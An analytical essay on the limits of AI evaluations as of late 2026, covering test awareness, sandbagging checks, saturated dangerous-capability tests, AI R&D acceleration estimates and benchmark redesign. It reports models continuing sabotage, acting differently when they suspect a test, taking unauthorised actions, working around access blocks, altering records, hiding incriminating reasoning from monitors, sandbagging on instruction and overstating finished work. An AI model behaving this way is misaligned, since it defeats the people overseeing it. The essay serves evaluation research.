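Opus 5 continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 runs (0.135%) and mentioned the possibility of a test in 2.8% of them. If it suspected a test only in the runs where it said so, its sabotage rate in runs it believed were real is at most 0.14%. If it silently recognised 95% of the runs as tests, that limit rises to 2.7%. Its lead over Opus 4.8 is therefore uncertain, because nobody knows how often either model silently recognises a test. Its lead over Mythos 5 looks safer, since 2.7% is only a fifth of 13.6%. But Mythos 5 may have continued the sabotage because it thought the scenario wasn't real. In a later audit, Anthropic found Mythos 5 significantly more willing than Opus 5 to take dangerous actions once convinced that it was in a simulation.

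The institute itself says it cannot be confident that good results on this test represent behaviour in deployment.

### Behavioural audits still separate recent models

Anthropic's automated audit covers far more kinds of conduct. An investigator model sets up a scenario, plays the user, and either simulates tools or connects real ones in a sandbox. A judge model then scores the result on several dozen traits. Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions from 2,100 scenarios for Claude Mythos 5.1, which scored slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. The audit has not saturated, and the newest model does not always score best.

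The audit's rankings don't simply follow how often models say they suspect a test. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 voiced suspicion significantly more often than earlier models and improved on Sonnet 4.6 in most alignment measures, as would be expected if recognising a test made models behave better. But Opus 5 scored best while voicing less suspicion than the models Anthropic compared it with. The audit may still be measuring how models act when they believe a scene is simulated but don't say so. Anthropic lists among the audit's limitations sandbox flaws that can reveal the test to the model and scenarios that may not unfold as real ones would.

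A model that knows it is being tested may also behave well for other reasons. Anthropic examined an early version of Mythos 5.1 with a tool that turns internal activations into short descriptions. In one scenario, a simulated user relied on the model for emotional support over many months. The descriptions referred to the conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. The model kept declining to make the user's major decisions and pointed them towards friends and a therapist, but it might have done the same for a real person.

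In other transcripts, the model apparently believed the environment was fake and took an unauthorised action. This is still concerning, because a model can mistake a real system for a simulated one. Anthropic drew most of these transcripts from a set already flagged as concerning, so they don't show how often either pattern occurs.

### A planted shortcut and replayed work

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports both a staged test and a replay of real work. For the staged test, OpenAI added a second, easier target, which a well-behaved model should leave alone, to the test infrastructure around the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI adds that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every real-world boundary.

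For the replay, OpenAI simulated Astra's work on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra drew about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, whereas in the staged test the fault vanished. The two tests measure different conduct, so the contrast doesn't prove that Astra recognised the trap, but the replay is the better guide to ordinary coding. Even the 53% figure may be too favourable, because the flags came from judging the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there.

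A model can also pass a test without recognising it if its training covered similar scenarios. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks. OpenAI partly addressed this problem by building some of its tests after Astra had finished training, so Astra could not have trained on those exact tests, though it may have trained on similar ones. In one of them, models met a warning or an access error in the middle of a task. Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra.

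Anthropic has reported substantial progress on its original blackmail scenarios, but in newer case studies agents altered records and hid a code change. Training may have fixed the behaviour only in the familiar scenarios, or the new ones may be harder.

### Failing on purpose

A model might benefit from sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than it can on a test of ability, for example to avoid restrictions. Anthropic sampled 800 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests of Mythos 5.1, and a grader model rated none above 1 out of 10 for signs of sandbagging. By the rule of three, the rate of sandbagging that the grader could recognise is below about 0.4%. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform without detection when instructed to. This doesn't show that Astra would do so without instructions, but it makes the absence of visible signs weaker evidence against sandbagging.

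Low scores can also have an honest cause. In a similar check on Opus 5, Anthropic looked more closely at 18 of 850 transcripts. In 16 of them, the model had found a way to get extra points from the scoring program and decided not to use it. Failing test tasks while doing comparable work for users would be a stronger sign of sandbagging.

### What a tester can do

Real traffic is the best starting point for a behaviour test. In an earlier study, the UK AI Security Institute ran real deployment tasks through its test software, and models couldn't reliably tell the results from the originals. They could still recognise its safety scenarios to some extent, possibly because the temptation to misbehave reveals the test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the scenario looked. A believable reason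 for the task may therefore help more than convincing file names.

Replayed conversations contain another model's replies, which can distort the comparison. Li and colleagues found that transcripts from different model families still got different scores after models rewrote up to the last nine messages. They recommend using traffic from the same family as the model under test. Anthropic uses real sessions sparingly for a similar reason.

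The second step is to compare the test with monitored deployment. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught Fable 5.1 working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A tester can't compare that rate with the failure rate on staged temptations, because most real work offers no temptation. The comparison has to use matching situations, such as every case in which a permission check blocks a command. If a model works around 10 of 500 staged blocks and 30 of 500 real ones, the difference is 3.2 standard errors, which is strong evidence that the staged test understates the problem. Monitoring is also incomplete, since it counts only what the monitor detects.

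Reports should include the model's awareness of being tested beside its score, as Li and colleagues advise. They should state how often the model voiced suspicion, how well it identified the test when asked, and the limit on its failure rate under each of those two figures. It also helps to rerun the test with a note saying that it is an evaluation. If bad behaviour drops sharply, the first score depended on how often the model didn't suspect a test. If nothing changes, either suspicion doesn't affect the model's behaviour or the model suspected a test all along. Steering can help distinguish these two cases, but it requires access to the model's internals.

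A tester can decline to give a verdict when a model's outputs express suspicion of being tested too often to correct for. Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that did this for one frontier model because such suspicion appeared so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

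## Dangerous-capability tests that models now pass

Developers also test whether a model can do dangerous things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Many of these tests are rule-out evaluations, which use a task that is easier than the dangerous activity but necessary for it. If the model fails, the developer concludes that it lacks the dangerous ability. A pass is much less informative, because the full activity also requires other skills.

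### Why a rule-out test expires

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. Models with the ability fail the test for it 2% of the time, perhaps because the testers didn't bring out everything the models could do. Models without it fail 60% of the time.

Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous, and 2 of those fail the test. Of the 900 safe models, 540 fail. Only 2 of the 542 failing models are dangerous, so a fail lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 0.4%. Of the 458 models that pass, 98 are dangerous, so a pass raises that probability to about 21%. Even when new, the test is far better at clearing a model than at showing that it is dangerous.

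Safe models then improve at the easier task:

| Safe models that fail | New models that fail | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | 0.4% | 21% |
| 30% | 27% | 0.7% | 13% |
| 10% | 9% | 2.2% | 11% |
| 2% | 2% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, the probability stays at the developer's initial 10% whether the model passes or fails. That 10% was a guess about an earlier generation of models and is probably too low for a more capable one. Dangerous models pass 98% of the time in every row, so a developer who checks only whether the test catches them would not notice the problem.

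A fail is weaker evidence that a model is not dangerous if it could have failed for another reason, such as refusing to answer. If refusals raised the share of dangerous models that fail from 2% to 20%, a fail in the first row would leave a 3.6% probability that the model is dangerous, nearly ten times as high as without refusals. For this reason, Anthropic runs many of its biology tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which is not trained to refuse. Even that version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks.

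### Anthropic's record up to early 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties a model's safeguards to capability thresholds. Two of these thresholds concerned weapons, and the lower one covered help for people with basic technical training. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model for which Anthropic could not rule out the lower threshold, though it could still rule out the higher one. In one trial, participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with Opus 4 as with the internet alone. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the lower threshold, but it applied the stricter safeguards anyway.

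By the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025, models had also saturated most of the autonomy and cybersecurity tests. To assess the model's AI research ability, Anthropic relied heavily on a survey of 18 employees who used it extensively. None of them thought it could replace a junior researcher.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed with Anthropic's conclusions about Opus 4.5 but thought the published evidence for them was weak. He would have been much less sure if he had relied on the system card alone. His confidence came largely from assuming that the model was not a big jump from its predecessors, and from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI agents can complete.

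Greenblatt made a separate complaint about each area:

- In biology, the case against the higher threshold seemed to depend mostly on one text-based trial, and the result was extremely close to the limit.
- In cybersecurity, Anthropic gave no threshold and no argument for its final judgement.
- In AI research, the survey would have cleared the model as long as most respondents thought that it couldn't automate a junior researcher's job and most put their own speed-up below threefold.

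The last complaint is the strongest. A majority of 18 is ten, so the model would still have passed if eight employees had said it could replace a junior researcher. Greenblatt argued that even a quarter saying so would be considerable evidence of danger. None of the 18 did, which is better, but by the exact version of the rule of three, that result is compatible with about 15% of similar staff saying it could. He recommended harder tasks that take a person a week or two, a better survey with a lower threshold, or a plain admission that the company was no longer making a judgement in some areas.

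Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. Anthropic described its cybersecurity tests as saturated and said that most of its automated autonomy tests no longer helped to rule out the next level. Later that month it rewrote its policy, dropping the commitment to pause development unilaterally if safeguards fell behind and adding periodic risk reports covering all its models. It explained the change partly by the problem in the table above. Models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials with real participants took so long that stronger models were released before the results were ready.

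METR (2026), the outside reviewer of the first risk report, concluded in May that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because people are poor at this kind of estimate. In METR's own 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and the survey, so readers outside the company could not check much of it.

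The survey problem became more pressing with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Technical staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, while Anthropic estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast. METR suspects that the fourfold estimate was too high.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind did

OpenAI reached the same point in cybersecurity in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's policy requires extra safeguards for models with "High" capability, and the company used three tests to decide whether a model was below that level: hacking puzzles, attacks on known software flaws, and operations in a simulated network. It regarded success on all three as necessary for High capability but not sufficient. GPT-5.3-Codex did well enough on all three that OpenAI could no longer rule out High capability, so it applied the safeguards without definitive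 evidence that the model had reached that level. OpenAI had made a similar precautionary decision for biology in 2025.

Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" below each of its critical capability levels. A model that reaches that threshold gets further testing, and stricter safeguards follow only if the testing shows the model has reached the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro reached the cybersecurity alert threshold in late 2025, when it solved nearly all of an older set of hard challenges but none of a newer set from start to finish. Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached it in February 2026, and after more tests Google DeepMind judged the model was still below the critical level.

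OpenAI's approach is safer when the tests are ambiguous, but it restricts legitimate users when there may be no added danger. It also only postpones the problem, because OpenAI will need tests that can rule out its higher "Critical" level. Google DeepMind's approach avoids unnecessary restrictions if the follow-up tests are good. But if every new model sets off the alert, the alert can't distinguish between models, and the decision depends entirely on the follow-up tests.

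### Mythos 5.1 and the biology tests

By September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, models had passed most of the automated biology tests. In two long tasks, the model designs a complex process for acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 on either task notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. It also scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, well above the expert average.

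A margin of 0.01 on the first task would be far too small to decide anything by itself. If the two tasks were independent and had the error rates from the first row of the table, passing both would raise a 10% probability to 40%. But both are virology tasks that draw on much of the same knowledge, so the second pass probably adds little evidence. The scores changed nothing in practice because Anthropic already treated its recent models as able to help people with basic training make known weapons, and it kept the matching safeguards.

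The third automated test in this group is an exception because Mythos 5.1 did badly on it. The task was to design DNA fragments that evade the screening used by companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic's "low concern" level required the model to meet five criteria for all ten target pathogens, and Mythos 5.1 met them for one. This low score does not rule out a dangerous capability, because Anthropic says the grader may reject valid approaches and accept designs that would not work biologically. Anthropic plans to drop the test.

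Anthropic's higher biology threshold concerns new weapons. A model crosses it if it can stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic has two automated tests for skills that such work would need, and Mythos 5.1 reached a notable level on both:

- In the first, a model studies measurements of RNA sequences, predicts the results for others and designs new ones. Mythos 5.1 beat the 75th percentile of 57 skilled human participants, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human on prediction.
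- In the second, it predicts whether altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble correctly. With no training data, Mythos 5.1 did better than a specialised protein model.

Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below the higher threshold. It describes the automated tests as necessary but not sufficient for judging models of this class, so the conclusion depended on people.

### Expert ratings in place of test scores

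Specialists in biology and chemistry worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that a world-leading expert might offer). No expert has yet given any model a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

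This is still a rule-out argument, but it uses expert ratings instead of a task. Unlike the saturated tests, the rating scale has room for higher scores. But the ratings are noisy, since three chemists who used the same model gave scores that spanned most of the scale. They also don't rank recent models reliably. The biologists who had tried both models rated Mythos 5.1 equal to or below Mythos 5, while Anthropic's overall view was that Mythos 5.1 had made modest gains.

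Some evidence points the other way. In a planning exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models. They had 16 hours to devise a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists' plans, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

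Anthropic agrees with the exercise's organisers that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise, which is uncomfortably close to the definition of the higher threshold. Five teams are too few to establish this, and the graders judged plans, which are far from a working product. The specialists also noticed technical problems that the model missed. But anyone relying on the judgement should give this exercise at least as much weight as the experts' ratings, because it compared people with and without scarce expertise, while the ratings are opinions.

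Anthropic judged the model to be below the threshold mainly because of weaknesses that the experts reported. The model produced few new ideas, accepted whatever framing the user gave it, offered overoptimistic plans and made errors that took expertise to catch. Most of this work used the helpful-only version, whose faults may be worse than the released model's, and Anthropic says this modestly reduces its confidence. Anthropic also restricted access to the riskiest kinds of biology help, although it had not found that the model crossed the threshold. Like OpenAI's precaution in cybersecurity, this makes the decision to add safeguards depend less on the test.

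### An alarming result called inconclusive

Anthropic also tests whether a model can run an influence campaign on its own. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that the company associates with its second tier of risk for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appears saturated and measures success against simulated people.

Both reasons are sound. A high score isn't evidence of danger if models that pose no such danger score just as high, and fooling a simulated audience may be easier than fooling a real one. But the same objections would apply to a reassuring result. A developer who accepts low scores and sets high ones aside will underestimate the risk.

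In the earlier example, 54.2% of models fail a working test and end up with an estimate of 0.4%, while 45.8% pass and end up at 21%, which averages out to the original 10%. If the developer disregards every pass and leaves those models at 10%, the average estimate falls to 4.8%, less than half the true figure. The developer can avoid this by declaring a test saturated before seeing the new model's score, or by showing that clearly weaker models already score as high. If the result is inconclusive, the developer still needs other evidence that the model is below the tier.

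### AI research without task tests

Anthropic has stopped running the old tests of AI research ability and did not use them for Mythos 5.1. Recent models had exceeded the highest human scores on many of them, so the company no longer gave the results much weight.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is dramatically accelerating progress, which the company takes to mean doubling the pace.

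The most important evidence on whether Mythos 5.1 could replace staff came from staff who had used it extensively in their own work. They found it far from a substitute, especially for senior researchers. It stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was, and ignored key instructions. It also scored below the level the company would expect of a replacement on CoBench, an internal test built from problems Anthropic's engineers had solved.

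Daily use covers far more kinds of work than a benchmark does, and a model can't easily saturate it. But Anthropic published no specific examples, so outsiders can't check its description. Some of the faults also concern conduct more than ability. A developer might fix a habit of overclaiming in the next round of training, so that habit is weak evidence that full automation is far off.

METR ran a few of its own tests on Mythos 5.1 over ten working days and reviewed the model's scores on 212 benchmarks. The model was much better than earlier ones at the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly under tight limits. It remained below expert level on an open-ended research task and on a test of conceptual argument. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't automate a frontier research project lasting several weeks. These results suggest that models will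 reach top scores first on suites of clearly scored tasks, while the skills that still limit them, such as judging what is worth trying, are harder to test.

### Measuring the pace of research

For the second condition, Anthropic tracks AECI, its own version of the multi-benchmark Epoch Capabilities Index. The newest models were very close together:

| Model | AECI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 |
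| Claude Opus 5 | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 |

All three intervals extend further up than down, as one would expect if few of the benchmarks were hard enough for these models. The index can't rank the three models. Anthropic used it to show a trend across many models, which it read as a single jump with Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old pace. It found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI, but warned that its indicators lag and would not easily show a very recent acceleration.

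Staff estimates of their own productivity measure something different from such a trend, so they can't replace it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why with a simple model in which progress comes from more computing power for training and from better methods. AI labour speeds up only the search for better methods, which also requires computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter about equally, the speed-up in methods is the square root of the speed-up in labour.

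Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress would require methods to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which implies that methods account for between half and two thirds of progress. A fourfold speed-up in labour, as staff reported for Mythos Preview, would make methods improve twice as fast and overall progress 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, consistent with Anthropic's estimate of less than a twofold speed-up. Doubling overall progress would take a labour speed-up of roughly six to nine times, and Cotra suggests about ten once the easiest discoveries have been made.

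A survey meant to detect the threshold would therefore have to distinguish a true fourfold speed-up from a true eightfold one. Self-reports are far too imprecise for that, since the programmers in METR's study got even the direction of the effect wrong. Anthropic's staff now informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which fits Cotra's estimate but shouldn't count for much as independent support.

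### METR's assessments in November 2026

In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

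This is the same problem as telling 0.81 from 0.80, though this measure has no ceiling. The central estimate reasonably supported the statement that progress was below the line, but no indicator was precise enough to tell 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models covered was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The report covered models as of 15 July, and METR published its review on 5 November, less than four months later. At twice the old pace, progress over that period would equal more than seven months of earlier progress.

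The same day, METR published a broader study of the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

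The public part of the case rests largely on AECI. Since October 2025 it had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. These figures make some acceleration likely, but they can't establish whether the factor is above or below two.

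They also show how much the trend depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could still see a single jump with Mythos Preview and no change in pace afterwards. Including the internal models makes that reading much harder to defend. Anthropic had presented the single jump as the better explanation in September, but two months later a few more data points had overturned it.

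METR had stronger evidence than this, but readers can't examine it. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

### A threshold met on expected progress

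Under the version of Anthropic's policy in force since July 2026, the company meets the research threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and if AI automation is a plausible cause. In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its study, concluded from the study and the policy that Anthropic had already met it.

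On 10 November the company amended its filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had said that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

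Based on its September observations, the outside evaluator METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with a verifiable result, mainly because of the speedrun contest and information from Anthropic. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. Assessing this one model could not show whether research as a whole was speeding up, because that depends on every model Anthropic uses internally and how much computing power it gives them.

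Acting on expected progress is a reasonable response to indicators that lag. If Anthropic had waited until it could demonstrate a sustained doubling, the models responsible would by then have been in use for months. The drawback is that the decision becomes a forecast, which outsiders can check only if they can see what went into it. They can't rely on the usual tests instead. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded from METR's own evaluations of public models that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

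## Extending or replacing a test that has run out of range

When a test no longer separates the best models, testers can rescore it, combine it with other tests, or build a new one. The table lists the options roughly in order of cost.

| Option | New work | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Rescore the same answers more finely | almost none | the answers still differ, but the summary score hides it |
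| Join existing tests on one scale | little, if the results exist | the question is how fast models are improving |
| Grade partial progress | a checker for each step | most models fail the complete task |
| Add harder items | experts to write and check them | the test measures the right thing but has become too easy |
| Measure difficulty in human time | people paid to attempt the tasks | outsiders need to understand the result |
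| Run trials with people | many participants, often for months | the question is what people can do with the model |

### Rescoring answers already collected

In the RNA test from Anthropic's biology suite, a model predicts how well RNA sequences will work and then designs new ones. Before Mythos 5, Anthropic reported the rank correlation between predicted and true values over all the test sequences, and the true value of the model's best design. Anthropic now finds that recent models differ more clearly on two other measures: how well a model predicts values within the best 5% of sequences, and the median value across its designs.

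The first change is justified because a model can get a high correlation over all sequences by telling useless ones from working ones, much as BLEU got a high correlation from two terrible translation systems. The second is justified because the value of the best design depends on a single success. Suppose two models submit 20 designs each, and 40% of the first model's designs work compared with 60% of the second's. Both will almost certainly have at least one working design, but the median design will usually fail for the first model and work for the second.

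The choice of measure can also change which model comes first. Before Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 had the highest prediction score over all sequences, and Mythos 5 had the highest on the top 5%. The second measure is more relevant to design, which depends on recognising the best sequences. But a tester who chooses the measure after seeing the results can find one that favours almost any model. If two models are equally good and the tester tries ten unrelated measures at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant difference.

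The same risk applies to the choice of test conditions. Anthropic ran its virus-shell test in five versions, which gave the models different training data and tools. Mythos 5.1 came first in two, was close to Mythos 5 in one, and was slightly behind Opus 5 in the other two. Anthropic set its threshold for a notable result only on the version without extra data or tools, so the other four couldn't affect whether Mythos 5.1 crossed it.

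A safe procedure is to choose the new measure using old models and then apply it unchanged to the next model. Anthropic kept its capability thresholds for the RNA test on the original measures because the human participants had worked towards those. The new measures help describe differences between models, but Anthropic has set no thresholds on them.

### Joining many tests on one scale

Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) because models' scores pass so quickly through the middle of any one benchmark's range. The index treats a whole benchmark roughly as item response theory treats a single question. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and a model's expected score follows the curve that the theory uses for a question.

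This lets the index compare models that have no test in common. Suppose all slopes are 1. Model A scores 60% on a medium test and model B scores 80%, which puts B 0.98 units above A. On a hard test, B scores 20% and model C scores 50%, which puts C 1.39 units above B. So C is about 2.4 units above A, although A and C never took the same test. Each comparison adds its own error to this estimate.

An early version combined existing scores from about 40 benchmarks and 200 models, so it took little work. In simulations with artificial data, Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. Real data are messier, as METR's wide range of estimates for Anthropic showed, but a trend can still be clear when models of similar ability can't be ranked.

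Combining benchmarks into one index doesn't make any of them harder. If a model scores near the maximum on every benchmark, the index gives only a lower limit on its capability, and a developer must add harder tests to extend the scale.

The index also reduces each model to one number. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives these scores:

| Model | Overall | Software engineering |
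|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

Astra's overall lead comes with a record 170 in mathematics, so the headline figure would mislead a company choosing a model for programming. The scores also change when Epoch AI updates the index. Its newsletter of 11 November 2026 listed Astra at 169, a three-point change that is larger than Astra's previous lead over Fable 5.1.

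### What overlapping intervals show

On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 score within about 2.5 points of each other, and their 95% intervals overlap heavily. The point estimates are therefore weak evidence for how the models rank, but the overlap doesn't show that they are equal.

Anthropic calculated the intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. Removing a hard benchmark on which all three models do well might lower all three scores together. Mythos 5.1 could then stay two or three points ahead of Mythos 5 in nearly every refit, even though their separate intervals overlap. To check this, a tester has to calculate the gap within each refit and report an interval for it. The comparison should use only benchmarks with results for both models, since the three scores seem to be based on different numbers of results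 (46 for Mythos 5.1, 64 for Opus 5 and 97 for Mythos 5).

The published intervals may also be too narrow. For a plain average, estimates from random 80% subsets scatter only about half as much as estimates from new sets of the original size. If the index behaves similarly and Anthropic didn't correct for this, the intervals should be about twice as wide. Even then, they would account only for uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks, not for an error common to all of them, such as one caused by training that improves test scores more than real work.

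### Grading partial progress

When a task has many steps, a model that fails at the first step gets the same pass-or-fail score as one that fails at the last. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the exploitation of a software flaw into 16 flags. The test covers 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives the vulnerable code and the official fix, and has 300 turns to get as far as it can.

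| Tier | Flags | What the model has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | run the faulty code |
| 4 | 3 | trigger the flaw, for example by causing a crash |
| 3 | 4 | control some memory inside V8's protective sandbox |
| 2 | 5 | locate, read or change memory outside the sandbox |
| 1 | 2 | redirect the program, then run code of its own |

A program checks each flag, so no language model has to judge the result. For example, to test whether an exploit can read memory, the program hides a random number and checks whether the exploit returns it. It repeats the test with a different memory layout, so a memorised address won't work.

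Eight publicly available models took the test in its standard form, and none reached the last flag on any of the 41 flaws. A pass-or-fail test would have scored all eight at zero. Lee and Brumley could see from the flags that the models routinely triggered crashes but mostly stalled before escaping the sandbox. GPT-5.5 got as far as redirecting the program on one flaw. Claude Mythos Preview, which was not public, reached the last flag on 18 of the flaws.

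Partial credit helps a test rank weaker models but does not raise its ceiling. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 captured an average of 11.80 flags, or 74% of the maximum, and 12.61 when the software prompted it to keep trying after it stopped early. It completed the full exploit in 222 of 410 runs across both set-ups, or 54%. The old pass-or-fail result is useful again for models at that level, because it is close to the middle of its range.

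Two other tests in Anthropic's cybersecurity suite have fewer grades and show a similar pattern. In the OSS-Fuzz test, models look for new flaws in open-source software, and in the Firefox 147 test they try to exploit known crashes.

| Model | OSS-Fuzz: any progress | OSS-Fuzz: top grade | Firefox: at least half credit | Firefox: full exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 targets | at least 98.0% | 98.0% |
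| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 targets | 90.0% | 88.4% |
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 targets | 87.2% | 52.4% |

Full exploits on Firefox clearly separate Mythos 5 from Opus 5, but the lower grades hardly do. On OSS-Fuzz, the difference between 17 and 4 targets is also unlikely to be chance if each model had the same number of attempts, but the difference between 17 and 13 could easily be. The Firefox test has little room left to rank future models, since Mythos 5.1 failed only 5 of its 250 attempts, and adding a grade between zero and half credit would not help.

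An average grade can also hide the most important difference between models. Suppose one model captures all 16 ExploitBench flags on half of the flaws and 8 on the rest, while another captures 12 on every flaw but never takes control of the program. Both average 12, but only the first can produce a complete exploit. Testers should therefore publish the success rate at each step alongside the average.

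The flags within a run build on one another, so 16 flags are not 16 independent items, and the precision of the average depends mainly on the number of flaws. All 41 flaws are in one program, and the results may not carry over to other programs.

### Adding harder items

If a test measures the right ability but has become too easy, the direct remedy is to use harder items. Anthropic dropped CyberGym, in which a model has to reproduce a known flaw, because models had saturated it. It now uses ExploitGym, in which a model starts from a working crash and has to turn it into unauthorised code execution. At its launch, *ExploitGym* reported 157 successes for Mythos Preview and 120 for GPT-5.5 out of nearly 900 tasks, so most of the scale was still unused.

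New items may not stay difficult for long. According to the co-founder of one security company, its agents beat every public cybersecurity benchmark within four weeks (Constantin, 2026, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*). A tester can make a test last longer by including some items that no current model can solve, although these items can't distinguish between today's models.

Harder tasks can also be harder to grade. A model in ExploitGym sometimes succeeds by exploiting a different flaw from the one it was given, so a language model has to check which flaw it used. In Anthropic's runs, the model being tested was also the judge. A model that grades its own attempts leniently could get a higher score, so using one fixed judge for all the models would make the comparison fairer.

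Expert-written items are expensive, which keeps tests small. For *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) worked with 14 specialist partners to make 206 tasks in 11 fields, or about 19 per field if evenly spread. With pass-or-fail grading, a score near 50% on 19 tasks has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The overall ranking is therefore much better supported than claims about which model is best in one field, such as chip design.

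### Using work that people have already done

Testers can avoid inventing hard tasks by collecting real ones. Anthropic's internal CoBench gives a model the company's code, logs, documents and messages as they existed at a past moment. The model has to find the cause of a problem that the company's engineers later solved. Another model grades its answer against the cause the engineers identified, which the tested model can't see.

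Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and possibly much more. A score well below that is evidence that a model couldn't replace them. A score above 85% would be only weak evidence that it could, because diagnosing faults is only part of the job. The 85% threshold is also a judgement about a hypothetical model, so it would help to know how engineers who hadn't seen the original solutions would score. If the recorded cause were wrong in one case out of six, even a perfect diagnostician would score about 83%, below the threshold.

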